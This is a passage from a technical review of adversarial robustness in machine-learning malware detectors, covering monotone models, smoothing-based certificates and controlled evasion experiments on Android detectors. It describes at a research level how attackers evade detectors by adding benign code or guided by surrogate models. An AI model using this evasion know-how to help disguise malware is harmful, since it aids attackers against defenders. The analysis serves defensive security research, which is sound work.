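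Detectors that monitor running programs can also meet this condition. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes models that analyse a program's execution log, in which each new line can raise but never lower the estimated probability of malware. Harmless-looking activity therefore cannot offset earlier malicious activity, and an alarm raised halfway through a run remains until the end.

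### Learning the features from attacks

Choosing features by hand takes expert knowledge of what attackers can do. ERDALT, the framework that Gimenez and colleagues propose, instead learns the preprocessing from pairs of original and altered malware. Suppose attackers can replace a call to `CreateFile` with an equivalent call to `CreateFileEx`. The first call's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so neither count suits a monotone model. Their sum doesn't change, so a monotone model can use it.

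ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. Its first layer, $L$, computes weighted sums of the original features. For each example attack, let $\delta$ be the change in the features. Training pushes the layer towards $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every $\delta$, and the layers above it are monotone. If an attacker makes several changes in a row, their effects add up, and because $L$ is linear,

$$L(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n) = L(\delta_1) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge 0 .$$

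The inputs to the monotone layers can therefore only rise, which means the score can only rise too. The proof requires the set of possible $\delta$ to be finite and the training data to contain all of them. It thus assumes that a given change affects every program's features in the same way, which isn't true of EMBER's character shares. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT "empirically" robust and don't claim a certificate.

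They tested it on Windows malware from families absent from the training data. In the table, the area under the curve (AUC) measures detection on unaltered files, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious files that were still detected after all eight black-box attacks, each limited to one minute.

| Detector on EMBER features | AUC | Robustness |
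|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone layers only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Learned linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees, fragile features removed | 93.8% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees, fragile features removed | 86.7% | 100% |

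On the full EMBER features, the monotone models were no more robust than the ordinary ones, because attackers could lower the features themselves. With suitable features, robustness rose sharply, but much of the improvement had little to do with monotonicity. Just removing the "fragile" features, those that at least one of the 1,033 example attacks had lowered, made ordinary boosted trees withstand every test attack, with a better AUC than ERDALT's. However, the ordinary trees' robustness isn't proven, and an attack designed for them might succeed. The results also don't show how well any of these detectors would withstand kinds of change that the examples didn't include.

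Gimenez and colleagues also tried 40 features, hand-picked because attackers without the source code would find them hard to reduce. Monotone trees on these features were never evaded but had an AUC of only 76.2%. An ordinary random forest had an AUC of 94.6% and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of files. Gimenez and colleagues consider the forest the best compromise, which is fair if the eight attacks are typical of what the detector will face.

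### Why a maximum resists additions and a sum does not

MalSets, an Android detector by Herzog and colleagues, gets its guarantee from how it combines evidence. A plain neural network starts by adding up positive and negative contributions from the features, as a linear model does, but it does this for many internal values, called channels.

Suppose a channel responds to SMS fraud by adding 3 if an app sends SMS, adding 2 if it reads contacts, and subtracting 2 for each harmless library. Malware that does both starts at 5. Adding three harmless libraries lowers the value to −1, which such networks usually replace with 0. The malware still has all its malicious features, but the channel no longer passes any sign of them to later layers.

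If the network takes the largest contribution instead of the sum, the channel starts at 3, the value for sending SMS. The added libraries contribute −2 each, and the maximum of 3, 2 and any number of −2s is still 3. In general, if $r(S)$ is the list of channel values for an app, then

$$r(S \cup o) = \max\big(r(S),\, r(o)\big) \ge r(S),$$

with the maximum taken separately for each channel. Additions can raise channels but never lower them.

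This is not enough, because an increase in one channel can still lower the final score. Suppose a second channel responds to signs of ordinary commercial software, and the final layer subtracts it from the first. The malware scores 3 − 0 = 3. If the attacker adds one feature that contributes 4 to the second channel, the first channel stays at 3 but the final score falls to 3 − 4 = −1. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, a white-box attacker succeeded in 96.5% of cases against a model that used the maximum but had an unconstrained final layer.

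Each channel in MalSets is a maximum over the input set $S$, so it can't fall when the attacker adds content $o$. The final layer has only non-negative weights, so the score can't fall either, which gives $f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$. Constraining only the final layer doesn't work in a network that sums, because its channels can still fall. The white-box attacker evaded such a network every time. A summing network becomes monotone only if every contribution to its channels is also non-negative. This restricts what it can learn much more severely than in MalSets, where weights before the maximum can have either sign.

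MalSets also doesn't use a fixed feature list. The other detectors in the comparison keep 10,000 strings chosen from the training data and ignore the rest, so they use only about 27% of a typical app's strings. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings had never occurred in the training year. MalSets uses a general-purpose text model to turn every string into 3,072 numbers, so a string that was absent from the training data can still count as evidence.

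### What the guarantee costs

Herzog and colleagues compared MalSets with twelve existing detectors on 224,965 apps from Google's app store, dated 2021 to 2024. About a tenth were malware, meaning that at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal had flagged them. They trained every detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it each month with labels for the 400 apps it classified with the least confidence. The results cover the last 30 months.

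Five simulated attackers each added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. One drew at random from all the pieces, and another drew only from those that would change the features. Two more queried the detector for scores, and the fifth, a white-box attacker, always picked the piece that lowered the score most. This stress test used precomputed effects of each piece on the features, without building and running every altered app.

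No attack evaded any monotone detector, as the proof implies. Thirteen detectors in the comparison lacked the constraint (eleven of the baselines and two unconstrained variants of MalSets). Against these, the white-box attack succeeded on an average of 96.4% of detected malware, and random additions succeeded on 62.3%. The random forest had looked fairly robust on Android when Demontis and colleagues attacked it through surrogates and added at most 30 features. The white-box attack, which targeted it directly and allowed more additions, evaded it every time.

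The price is lower detection when nobody is attacking. The table gives F1 out of 100 for matched pairs of detectors:

| Form of model | Ordinary | Monotone | Ordinary, under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over strings (monotone version: MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| Plain neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 0.0 |

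The monotone detectors' scores stay the same under attack. On unattacked apps, MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve baselines, but every detector scored low in that test. Its attack success rate of 0% also excludes malware that it misses even without an attack.

Monotone detectors lose accuracy because they can't count harmless features in an app's favour. If a harmless app contains every feature of some piece of malware, plus others, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this applies to 32% of malware with the 10,000-string list, 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all strings. When apps are described in more detail, malware is more likely to have a feature that any given harmless app lacks, which helps to explain why MalSets loses less accuracy than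 the others.

The text model may matter less. A variant that combined the maximum with a plain list of 100,000 strings reached an F1 of 40.5, slightly above MalSets, but its confidence scores were less useful for identifying wrong verdicts.

Regular retraining also narrows the advantage. In a further test, the attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onwards, and analysts labelled samples from a pool that included the altered apps. The ordinary version of MalSets recovered to an F1 of 36.7, compared with 38.4 for MalSets, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Its F1 fell to 30.3 against an attacker who kept adding code until the detector was no longer uncertain enough about the app for it to be worth labelling. Ordinary boosted trees recovered much less, to 9.1 against the first attacker and 5.4 against the second, compared with 23.9 for monotone ones.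 The guarantee is therefore most useful to an operator whose detector doesn't recover well from retraining, or who can't count on analysts to label evasive samples correctly.

### Removal, disguise and poisoning

Herzog and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that remove or disguise malicious features. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measured how much this exclusion matters for PDF files. A PDF consists of objects arranged in a tree. For about 99% of malicious files, no number of inserted objects could change the verdict of their monotone boosted trees. When the attacker could delete one main branch of the PDF's tree, the guarantee held for at most 8.8% of malicious files, and when the attacker could delete two, it held for none.

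Failing this check doesn't mean that a working attack exists. An exact search in feature space evaded the monotone trees on all 3,416 test files, using at most 15 feature changes, but none of the resulting PDFs was still malicious, because the search had deleted the exploit. Chen and colleagues then designed an attack that could also move the exploit to another place in the document. It evaded the monotone trees on every file, using at most about ten feature changes, and the files remained malicious.

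They also trained a neural network to withstand combinations of small insertions and deletions. An attack adapted to this network had to change at least 263 features to evade it, but the network had no guarantee against large insertions. Smoothing, which takes a vote over altered copies or pieces of a file, similarly protects against removals only up to a fixed size. Monotone detectors, by contrast, protect against additions of any size but not against removals.

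The guarantee also applies only to additions made to a file that the detector already flags. An attacker can instead start from a harmless document and insert the malicious part, leaving out other suspicious features of the original malware. Chen and colleagues made 250 such files. The monotone trees caught 48.8% of them, while the ordinary network caught none.

The proof also assumes that the feature extractor still reports every original feature after the additions. MalConv's padding broke this assumption, which nobody noticed at first, and any change to an extractor means checking the assumption again. The guarantee applies to only one trained version of a detector, so a retrained version may miss malware that the previous one flagged.

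The guarantee doesn't stop attackers from weakening the detector by poisoning its training data. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers have not influenced this data, and Herzog and colleagues warn that someone could add malicious features to harmless training samples. Unlike an ordinary model, a monotone model can't account for such samples by giving negative weights to other features they share.

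### Running a monotone detector beside an ordinary one

Monotone detectors are robust, but only to attacks that add content. A correctly built one can't be evaded this way, however much is added, and no future attack method will change that. This most hinders attackers who can't rewrite the malware they use, for example because they bought it without the source code. Attackers who can rewrite it may still evade detection by replacing a suspicious function with an equivalent one. Detection rates are also too low for most operators to rely on a monotone detector alone.

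An operator can use monotone and ordinary detectors together. Incer and colleagues combined their two sets of trees, counting a program as malware if either set flagged it. With stricter thresholds to limit false alarms, the monotone trees caught 56% of malware and the ordinary trees 69%. Together they caught 73% at a false positive rate of about 1.1%, close to what the ordinary trees achieved alone. Adding content can't help the 56% caught by the monotone trees evade detection, but it can still help the other 17%.

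Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after reading the work of Incer and colleagues. Its monotone models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, and another model combines all their outputs. The monotone models ignore digital certificates because malware authors had obtained trusted ones, in many cases by impersonating legitimate businesses. Microsoft reports that each month, on an average of 200,000 devices, one of these models blocks malware that no other model catches. The company doesn't report how much of that malware contained harmless content added to evade detection.

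## Certificates from voting over altered copies or pieces of a file

Smoothing is a second kind of provable defence. The detector classifies many incomplete versions of a file and takes a majority vote, so a change that can affect only a few votes cannot overturn a large majority. Unlike monotonicity, smoothing covers removed and replaced content as well as added content, but only up to a limited amount.

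The guarantee is a certificate, a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the verdict on a given file. A file's certified radius is the largest size of change that the proof covers. The monotone guarantee that Gimenez and colleagues describe covers every flagged file, whereas with smoothing the defender has to compute a radius for each file, and some files get none.

### Voting over random copies

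In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) smooth MalConv by deleting bytes at random. They make many copies of a file, delete each byte in each copy with probability $p$, and classify what is left. At $p = 99.5\%$, a copy of a million-byte file keeps about 5,000 bytes. They train MalConv on files reduced in this way, because models trained in the usual way tend to do badly on them.

They measure the attacker's change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes, and we apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered file. If the deletions happen to remove all $r$ replaced bytes, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. This happens with probability $p^r$. The attacker can therefore lower $\mu$, the share of copies that vote "malware",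 by at most $1 - p^r$. The verdict is safe as long as $\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge 1/2$, which gives a certified radius of

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this radius also holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, anywhere in the file. At a deletion rate of $p = 99.5\%$, the radius is 119 bytes if 95% of copies vote "malware" and 138 bytes, the maximum for any file, if all of them do.

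Appended content counts as an insertion like any other. If the attacker can only insert, the share of malware votes can't fall below $\mu p^r$, and the radius in the example rises from 119 to 128 bytes. (The paper's summary table lists this bound under deletions, because the derivation counts edits from the altered file back to the original.)

A file has too many possible altered copies to classify them all, so Huang and colleagues estimate $\mu$ from a sample. They use 1,000 copies to reach a verdict and another 4,000 to find a lower bound on $\mu$ at 95% confidence. The certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence, and the remaining doubt comes only from sampling. Checking every file within 128 bytes of the original would take more than $10^{308}$ classifications.

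They tested the method on two collections of Windows programs, with the false positive rate set at 0.5%:

| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | None | 98.9% | None |
| Public sources | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Public sources | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Public sources | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VirusTotal | None | 98.9% | None |
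| VirusTotal | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VirusTotal | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the first collection. The median radii are already almost as large as the formula allows, so a better model would hardly increase them. The only way to increase them much is to delete more bytes from each copy, which soon leaves too little to classify. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying changes as large as 1% of a file means keeping only about 69 bytes per copy. Certifying an insertion as large as the file itself means keeping less than one byte on average.

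Defenders can gain a little by requiring less than a majority vote to call a file malware. Huang and colleagues also tried labelling a file as malware if at least 5% of its altered copies were classified that way. They made the underlying model stricter to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The median radius for malware rose from 137 to 578 bytes, and the share of missed malware stayed at about 7%. The radius for harmless files fell to 10 bytes, which matters less because attackers seldom want a harmless file flagged.

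The certificates are slow to compute. Ordinary MalConv classified the 13,904 test files from public sources in five minutes, but certifying them at a deletion rate of 95% took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. Most of that time probably went into making the copies. In a separate timing test on a 1 MB file, making the copies took about 9 seconds and classifying them took less than a tenth of a second. Huang and colleagues note that their code was not optimised.

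### Voting over pieces

De-randomised smoothing replaces the random copies with fixed pieces of the file, each of which gets one vote. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the 2 MB that MalConv reads into between 4 and 24 equal windows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller pieces of 512 to 4,096 bytes. Both papers train the model on single pieces and give each piece the label of the whole file, so a piece of a malicious file is labelled malicious even if it holds only an icon. The detector can classify every piece, so these certificates hold with certainty rather than at a confidence level.

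Both papers measure a change by the size of the contiguous block that the attacker alters. A block of $b$ bytes overlaps at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{b}{w} \right\rceil + 1$$

pieces of $w$ bytes each, where the extra 1 allows for a block that straddles a boundary. In the worst case, every overlapped piece switches from "malware" to "benign", which costs one side a vote and gives the other side one. If $n_m$ pieces vote "malware" and $n_b$ vote "benign", the verdict is safe against overwriting when

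$$n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta .$$

Both papers count a tie as malware.

For example, a file of 1,048,576 bytes could be cut into 32 pieces of 32,768 bytes, with 22 votes for malware and 10 for benign. Overwriting a block that touches 6 pieces produces at worst a 16 to 16 tie, which still counts as malware, but touching 7 can flip the verdict. By the formula, no single overwritten block of up to 163,840 bytes can flip it. An attacker who can scatter changes might succeed by altering one byte in each of 7 pieces. The random-deletion method could certify the file against a change of 7 bytes wherever they are.

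Appending content adds benign votes without removing any malware votes. Twelve harmless-looking pieces tie the vote at 22 to 22, and a thirteenth makes the verdict benign. The attacker therefore has to add about 426,000 bytes, or 41% of the file's size.

Inserting content in the middle of a file is harder to certify because it shifts all the later bytes across the boundaries between pieces. Saha and colleagues include insertion in their threat model, but their formula assumes that pieces outside the altered block stay the same, so their certificate covers overwriting and appending but not insertion ahead of existing content. They acknowledge the shift when they discuss an attack that enlarges a file's header. That attack succeeded on 98% of malware against ordinary MalConv, 78% against the version with 8 windows and 1% against the version with 24.

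Gibert and colleagues deal with this by padding the header and each section of the program to a whole number of pieces before cutting the file. Content inserted between two sections then occupies its own pieces and leaves those of the existing sections unchanged. Because such insertions mostly add votes rather than changing existing ones, they require a margin of only $\Delta$ instead of $2\Delta$.

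That margin is one vote too small in some cases. Suppose a file is split into pieces of 512 bytes that vote 3 to 1 for "malware", and the last piece, which votes "malware", has 12 unused bytes. An attacker appends 13 bytes, so $\Delta = 2$ and the theorem certifies the file. But the first 12 bytes can flip the last piece's vote, and the thirteenth starts a new piece that can also vote "benign", making the vote 3 to 2 for "benign". Requiring one more vote for each inserted block fixes this and would make little difference for files with many pieces. An attacker who adds a section also has to change the header, so the defender must count the header's pieces as overwritten.

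Gibert and colleagues tested files of up to 1 MB. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and can certify, for MalConv with pieces of 512 bytes:

| Size of change, as a share of the file | Overwritten | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
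| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from majority voting, since a change that reaches more than half the pieces can change the verdict even if every piece originally voted the same way. Accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1%, against 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. On an ordinary processor, a verdict took 0.05 seconds instead of 0.01, while random deletion with only 20 copies took 0.27. The slowdown depends on the network, and for another one the time rose from 0.05 to 0.67 seconds.

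Saha and colleagues report much lower certified accuracy. With 8 windows, their detector correctly classified 97.8% of unaltered files but could certify only 40.9% against an altered 250 KB block. With 24 windows, it correctly classified 90.2% and could certify 45.1% against a 240 KB block. Accuracy on unaltered files fell because using more windows makes each one smaller and less likely to contain enough evidence.

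The two sets of results are not comparable. Saha and colleagues fix the size of the change in bytes, whereas the other results measure it as a percentage of the file, and 10% of a 100 KB file is only 10 KB. Short files also have few votes in Saha and colleagues' scheme, which ignores windows that contain only padding. A 500 KB file fills two of the eight windows, so it cannot reach the margin of four votes that the smallest certificate requires.

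Accuracy under plain majority voting also doesn't show how a detector would perform at a low false positive rate. Ponte and colleagues set most detectors in their benchmark to a false positive rate of 1% but didn't adjust the smoothed ones, because changing their output might invalidate the certificates. Detectors that use engineered features did better on almost every measure in that benchmark.

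### A radius measured in features

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply random smoothing to engineered features instead of bytes. They describe each Windows program with 2,381 EMBER features, divided into groups of about 50, and make 50 copies of these features. In each copy, they set a fifth of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. LightGBM, a boosted tree ensemble, classifies each copy.

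From the vote they compute $p_{\text{lower}}$, a lower bound on the true share of copies that support the verdict. They use the Wilson score interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample, at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius just under 0.3.

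This radius is a straight-line distance between two lists of features, not a number of bytes. The 99.9% refers only to sampling error in the vote. Giri and colleagues give no bound on how far an edit to a real program can move its features. For example, if the feature for file size is measured in bytes, adding one byte moves it by 1, which is more than the radius. Huang and colleagues' certificate also rests on sampling, but it covers every file within the stated number of edits, including every working program.

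The formula also fails to give a valid certificate within feature space. It comes from work on images, where noise is added to every input value, but here the noise reaches only about 8% of the features in each copy. Suppose a model calls a file malicious whenever a certain feature is below 0.5, and a malicious file has a value of 0.499. The feature stays unchanged in 72% of copies, becomes zero in 20% and gets noise in 8%. About 96% of copies therefore vote "malware", and the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. But if an attacker raises the feature by just 0.002, all the unchanged copies vote "benign" and the verdict flips.

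The experiments support a weaker claim, that the smoothed model tolerates random damage to its input. Giri and colleagues used a program that rewrites malware's instructions without changing what they do. This barely affected either model, with the ordinary one still catching 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one 99.86%. The smoothed model did clearly better only when they also added noise directly to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, it caught 99.6% and the ordinary model 84.1%. However, the smoothed model had been trained on similar noise, and an attacker would not choose changes at random.

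They also smoothed MalConv by adding noise to its internal representation of each byte. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.7% to 98.3%. After random corruption of 40% of the bytes, the smoothed version was right on 94.8% of files and the ordinary one on 65.5%. However, the test provides little evidence about evasion, because the ordinary version still caught all the malware and its errors were all false alarms.

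### What a limit on size is worth

A certified radius means less for a program than for an image, because malware authors can often add megabytes as easily as kilobytes. The sizes of published attacks vary enormously. Huang and colleagues measured the median change that five of them made to MalConv's input files:

| What the attack changes | Median change |
|---|---|
| Header fields that don't affect how the program runs | 17 bytes |
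| Unused bytes in an old part of the header | 58 bytes |
| Position of blocks of code | 17.2 KB |
| Unused gaps between sections and data at the end | 34.7 KB |
| Sections copied from harmless programs | 2.10 MB |

The typical certificate of 137 bytes covers only the first two attacks, which succeeded on less than 1% of malware even against ordinary MalConv. The largest attack is about 15,000 times the size of the certificate. Smoothing can help or hurt against attacks too large for the certificate to cover. With 97% of bytes deleted, it lowered the success rate of the attack with copied sections from 99.2% to 54.1% on one collection, but raised it from 76.2% to 100% on the other.

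Huang and colleagues defend the limit as a rough measure of the attacker's work. Many attacks repeat small edits until a version evades detection, so a larger distance means more rounds of searching. They also point to YARA, a widely used tool for hand-written detection rules. In a sample of files, 83% of rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could defeat most of those matches with a change small enough for some of Huang and colleagues' certificates to cover. But they concede that certifying against changes of thousands or millions of bytes remains an open problem.

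Certificates from voting over pieces come closer to such sizes. Gibert and colleagues argue that voting forces attackers to add a lot of content, whereas a few hundred bytes can be enough to evade other byte-based detectors. When they combined several attacks on 500 malicious files, ordinary MalConv still caught 33.0% of the altered files, MalConv with random deletion caught 66.0%, and MalConv with voting over pieces caught 85.2%, of which the certificate guaranteed 81.6%. They acknowledge that an attacker can still outvote the malicious pieces by adding as much harmless content as the original file contains.

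Their reply is convincing only where a larger file hinders the attacker. For example, an operator might remove data that the program never loads, or the attacker might need a small file to deliver the malware unnoticed. Otherwise, doubling a 500 KB program takes little more effort than adding 500 bytes, and the attacker can copy the extra content from any harmless program whose pieces the detector classifies as benign.

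## Controlled experiments on Android detectors

Most detectors have neither a monotone guarantee nor a certificate, so researchers can judge their robustness only by attacking them. To compare how well model classes resist evasion, they have to train the models on the same apps and let the same attackers make the same kinds of change. Android suits such tests because linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks can all take Drebin's list of strings as input.

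### Limiting the weights of a linear model

In 2017, Demontis and colleagues tried to make Drebin harder to evade while keeping it linear. Drebin's weights come from a support vector machine (SVM), a training method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between malware and harmless apps. Such a model may depend heavily on a few strings, and an attacker can then lower the score a lot by changing only those.

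Suppose an attacker changes $K$ features and turns $x$ into $x'$. If $|w_{(1)}| \ge |w_{(2)}| \ge \dots$ are the sizes of the weights in descending order, then

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j| .$$

The average drop per change cannot exceed the average of the $K$ largest weights, so it cannot exceed the largest one. Demontis and colleagues' detector, Sec-SVM, is an SVM trained with a lower and an upper limit on every weight. If no weight is larger than 0.5 in size, an app that scores 3 needs at least six changes to reach 0, whereas adding a single string would be enough if that string had a weight of −3.

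The drawback is that Sec-SVM has to rely on many strings, some of them redundant, where an ordinary SVM might need only a few. Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by adding each candidate's accuracy on unaltered apps to its accuracy under a simulated white-box attack. They argued that an attacker who has to change many features may be unable to do so without breaking the malware.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many features an attacker must change to evade Sec-SVM. Its white-box attack could add content or disguise existing content, and it evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM on all 100 test apps. It changed an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. The limits made the attacker change about six times as many features, but six changes are too few to do much damage to an app. The altered apps were only 0.17% larger on average, and 46 of the 50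 that the researchers ran still behaved as before.

Sec-SVM's advantage was much smaller against a cruder attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which copies whole blocks of code from harmless apps and adds side-effect features with each block. Scano and colleagues counted 20.7 changed features for Drebin and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, a difference that would hardly matter to an attacker using this method.

### Seven models under the same attacks

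McFadden and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far. They split each year's apps into random halves, trained the attacker's surrogate on one half and the target on the other, and tested on malware from the following year. The attackers could only add code fragments from harmless apps, and nearly all of them chose from the same collection. The attackers saw only the target's verdicts and had twenty queries per sample.

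The test included only malware that all seven models detected before the attack. This makes the success rates comparable across models, but it leaves out much of the malware. Without any attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022.

McFadden and colleagues' attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Training against the surrogate produces a policy, a general rule for which fragment to add next and when to use a query. The attacker then applies this policy to new malware and to the real target. The older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds the fragment that lowers the surrogate's score most. A third attack picks fragments at random.

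The table gives attack success rates for the matched setting, where surrogate and target share the model type, the features and the training year:

| Detector | Type of model | REPLICANT | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (Drebin) | Linear | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
| Sec-SVM | Linear, limited weights | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | Plain neural network | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
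| RAMDA | Network that first compresses the features | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| HCC | Network trained to group similar apps | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | Network trained by reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |

REPLICANT succeeded on at least 90% of the malware against each of the seven models, none of which is monotone, and needed an average of only 3.6 queries.

Attacks had the lowest success rate against DRMD in every column, but its lead over the next model shrinks from 39 points under the greedy attack to 3 under REPLICANT, which is within the margin of error. Testing with the greedy attack alone would have made DRMD look far more robust than the other six models. McFadden and colleagues tried ten attacks in all, and their success rates against DRMD ranged from 14.5% to 90.2%. RAMDA was the second hardest model to evade with the greedy attack and the easiest with REPLICANT.

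The greedy attack's failure against DRMD also depended on what the attacker knew. In McFadden and colleagues' test, the attack had to rely on a surrogate's scores and succeeded on only 25.2% of malware. In Herzog and colleagues' white-box test, which allowed up to 100 additions, the same attack had an average success rate of 96.4% over the thirteen detectors without a monotone constraint, including DRMD. Even if it always succeeded against the other twelve, its success rate against DRMD must have been at least 52% to produce that average.

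When McFadden and colleagues gave a version of REPLICANT white-box access, the remaining differences between models almost vanished. This version succeeded on 99.9% of malware, averaged over all seven models and up to three years of test data.

The same table shows that limiting the weights helps mainly against random additions, which succeeded 54.3% of the time against Sec-SVM and 74.2% against the ordinary SVM. The two detectors hardly differed against attackers with a good surrogate. Spreading the weights makes random additions less likely to succeed, but it doesn't stop an attacker who knows roughly which strings help and can add as many as necessary.

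The ranking also depends on how researchers label the data. In their main results, McFadden and colleagues count an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flag it. When they required four, REPLICANT succeeded against DRMD every time, and the random forest became the hardest model to evade, with attacks succeeding 93.8% of the time. They say attacks did better with the stricter labels because the surrogates were more accurate and because the detectors missed less malware, so the test included more of it.

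All the detectors became easier to evade as they aged. Across all pairings of surrogate and target, REPLICANT succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the target's own training year, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. The later malware that a detector still catches may lie closer to its threshold, which would leave the attacker less to do.

### Why a wrong guess about features costs more

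Real attackers seldom have a surrogate that matches the target. McFadden and colleagues therefore tested every combination of seven models, three feature sets and two training years for both the surrogate and the target, which gives the 1,764 pairings. The feature sets were Drebin's 10,000 strings, APIGraph's groups of system calls with similar functions, and the RAMDA detector's 379 features.

They also compared two ways to use a surrogate. The attacker can alter the malware until it evades the surrogate, then send that version to the target without further changes. Or the attacker can use the learned policy against the target itself, adding more fragments each time the target labels the malware malicious.

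| What differs between surrogate and target | Fixed version | Policy, up to 20 queries | Average queries with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training samples | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Model type | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| Average over all pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

Not knowing the training year did not reduce the attacker's success. Guessing the wrong model type reduced it by 9 points, and guessing the wrong feature set reduced it by 18.

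If the attacker's model differs from the target only in type, the attacker still knows exactly how each added fragment changes the target's input. The target's boundary between "malicious" and "benign" lies elsewhere, but the attacker can usually reach it with more additions and a few more queries. If the feature set differs, some additions may not change the target's input, and extra queries do not help with those. For example, an attacker whose model uses Drebin's strings may add fifty of them to an app, but a detector that uses RAMDA's 379 features may register only a handful.

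The opposite mistake also weakens the attack. An attacker who learned on RAMDA's features knows how to influence only a small part of what a Drebin-based detector uses, and has to rely on side effects for the rest. McFadden and colleagues found that the losses occurred mostly in pairings that involved RAMDA's features, especially when the surrogate used them.

McFadden and colleagues reject the idea that a small, carefully chosen feature set is a defence, because the attack succeeded on 92.5% of malware when the surrogate also used RAMDA's features, compared with 98.8% for Drebin's features and 98.3% for APIGraph's. Most of the apparent robustness came from the attacker guessing the wrong features. An operator who keeps an unusual feature set secret gains some protection, but one who uses Drebin's published format should expect attackers to have it too.

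DRMD benefited most from attackers' ignorance. When the attacker's surrogate differed from it in model type, features and training year, fixed versions evaded it only 4.2% of the time and the policy 41.1%. That is a real obstacle for an attacker with twenty queries and no knowledge of the target. But a defender can't count on it, since DRMD missed 90.2% of the altered malware when the surrogate matched.

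Perhaps the most discouraging result for defenders is that random additions worked at least as well as those guided by the scores of a badly matched surrogate. Averaged over all pairings, an attacker who chose at random which fragments to add and when to query succeeded on 59.4% of malware. EvadeDroid, an older attack that keeps only the additions that lower a surrogate's score, succeeded on 56.6%.

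### Whether the altered apps still work

McFadden and colleagues calculated how each fragment would change the features instead of building and running every altered app, so their success rates are too high if the additions would break some of the malware.

Scano and colleagues showed that this can happen often. Earlier researchers had mostly checked that an altered app installs and starts. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered apps on a real phone, operated both the same way, and compared their system calls. The original code for Pierazzi and colleagues' attack built only 4 of 100 altered apps when aimed at Drebin and none when aimed at Sec-SVM. Those 4 installed but did not run. After two repairs, all the tested apps ran, but only 32 of 50 made the same system calls as the originals (the paper's text gives 38).

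AdvDroidZero, another attack that copies code from harmless apps, preserved the behaviour of only 28 of 50 apps. It evaded Drebin with 84% of apps within 40 queries, but Scano and colleagues estimate that the rate falls to 48% when counting only malware that still works.

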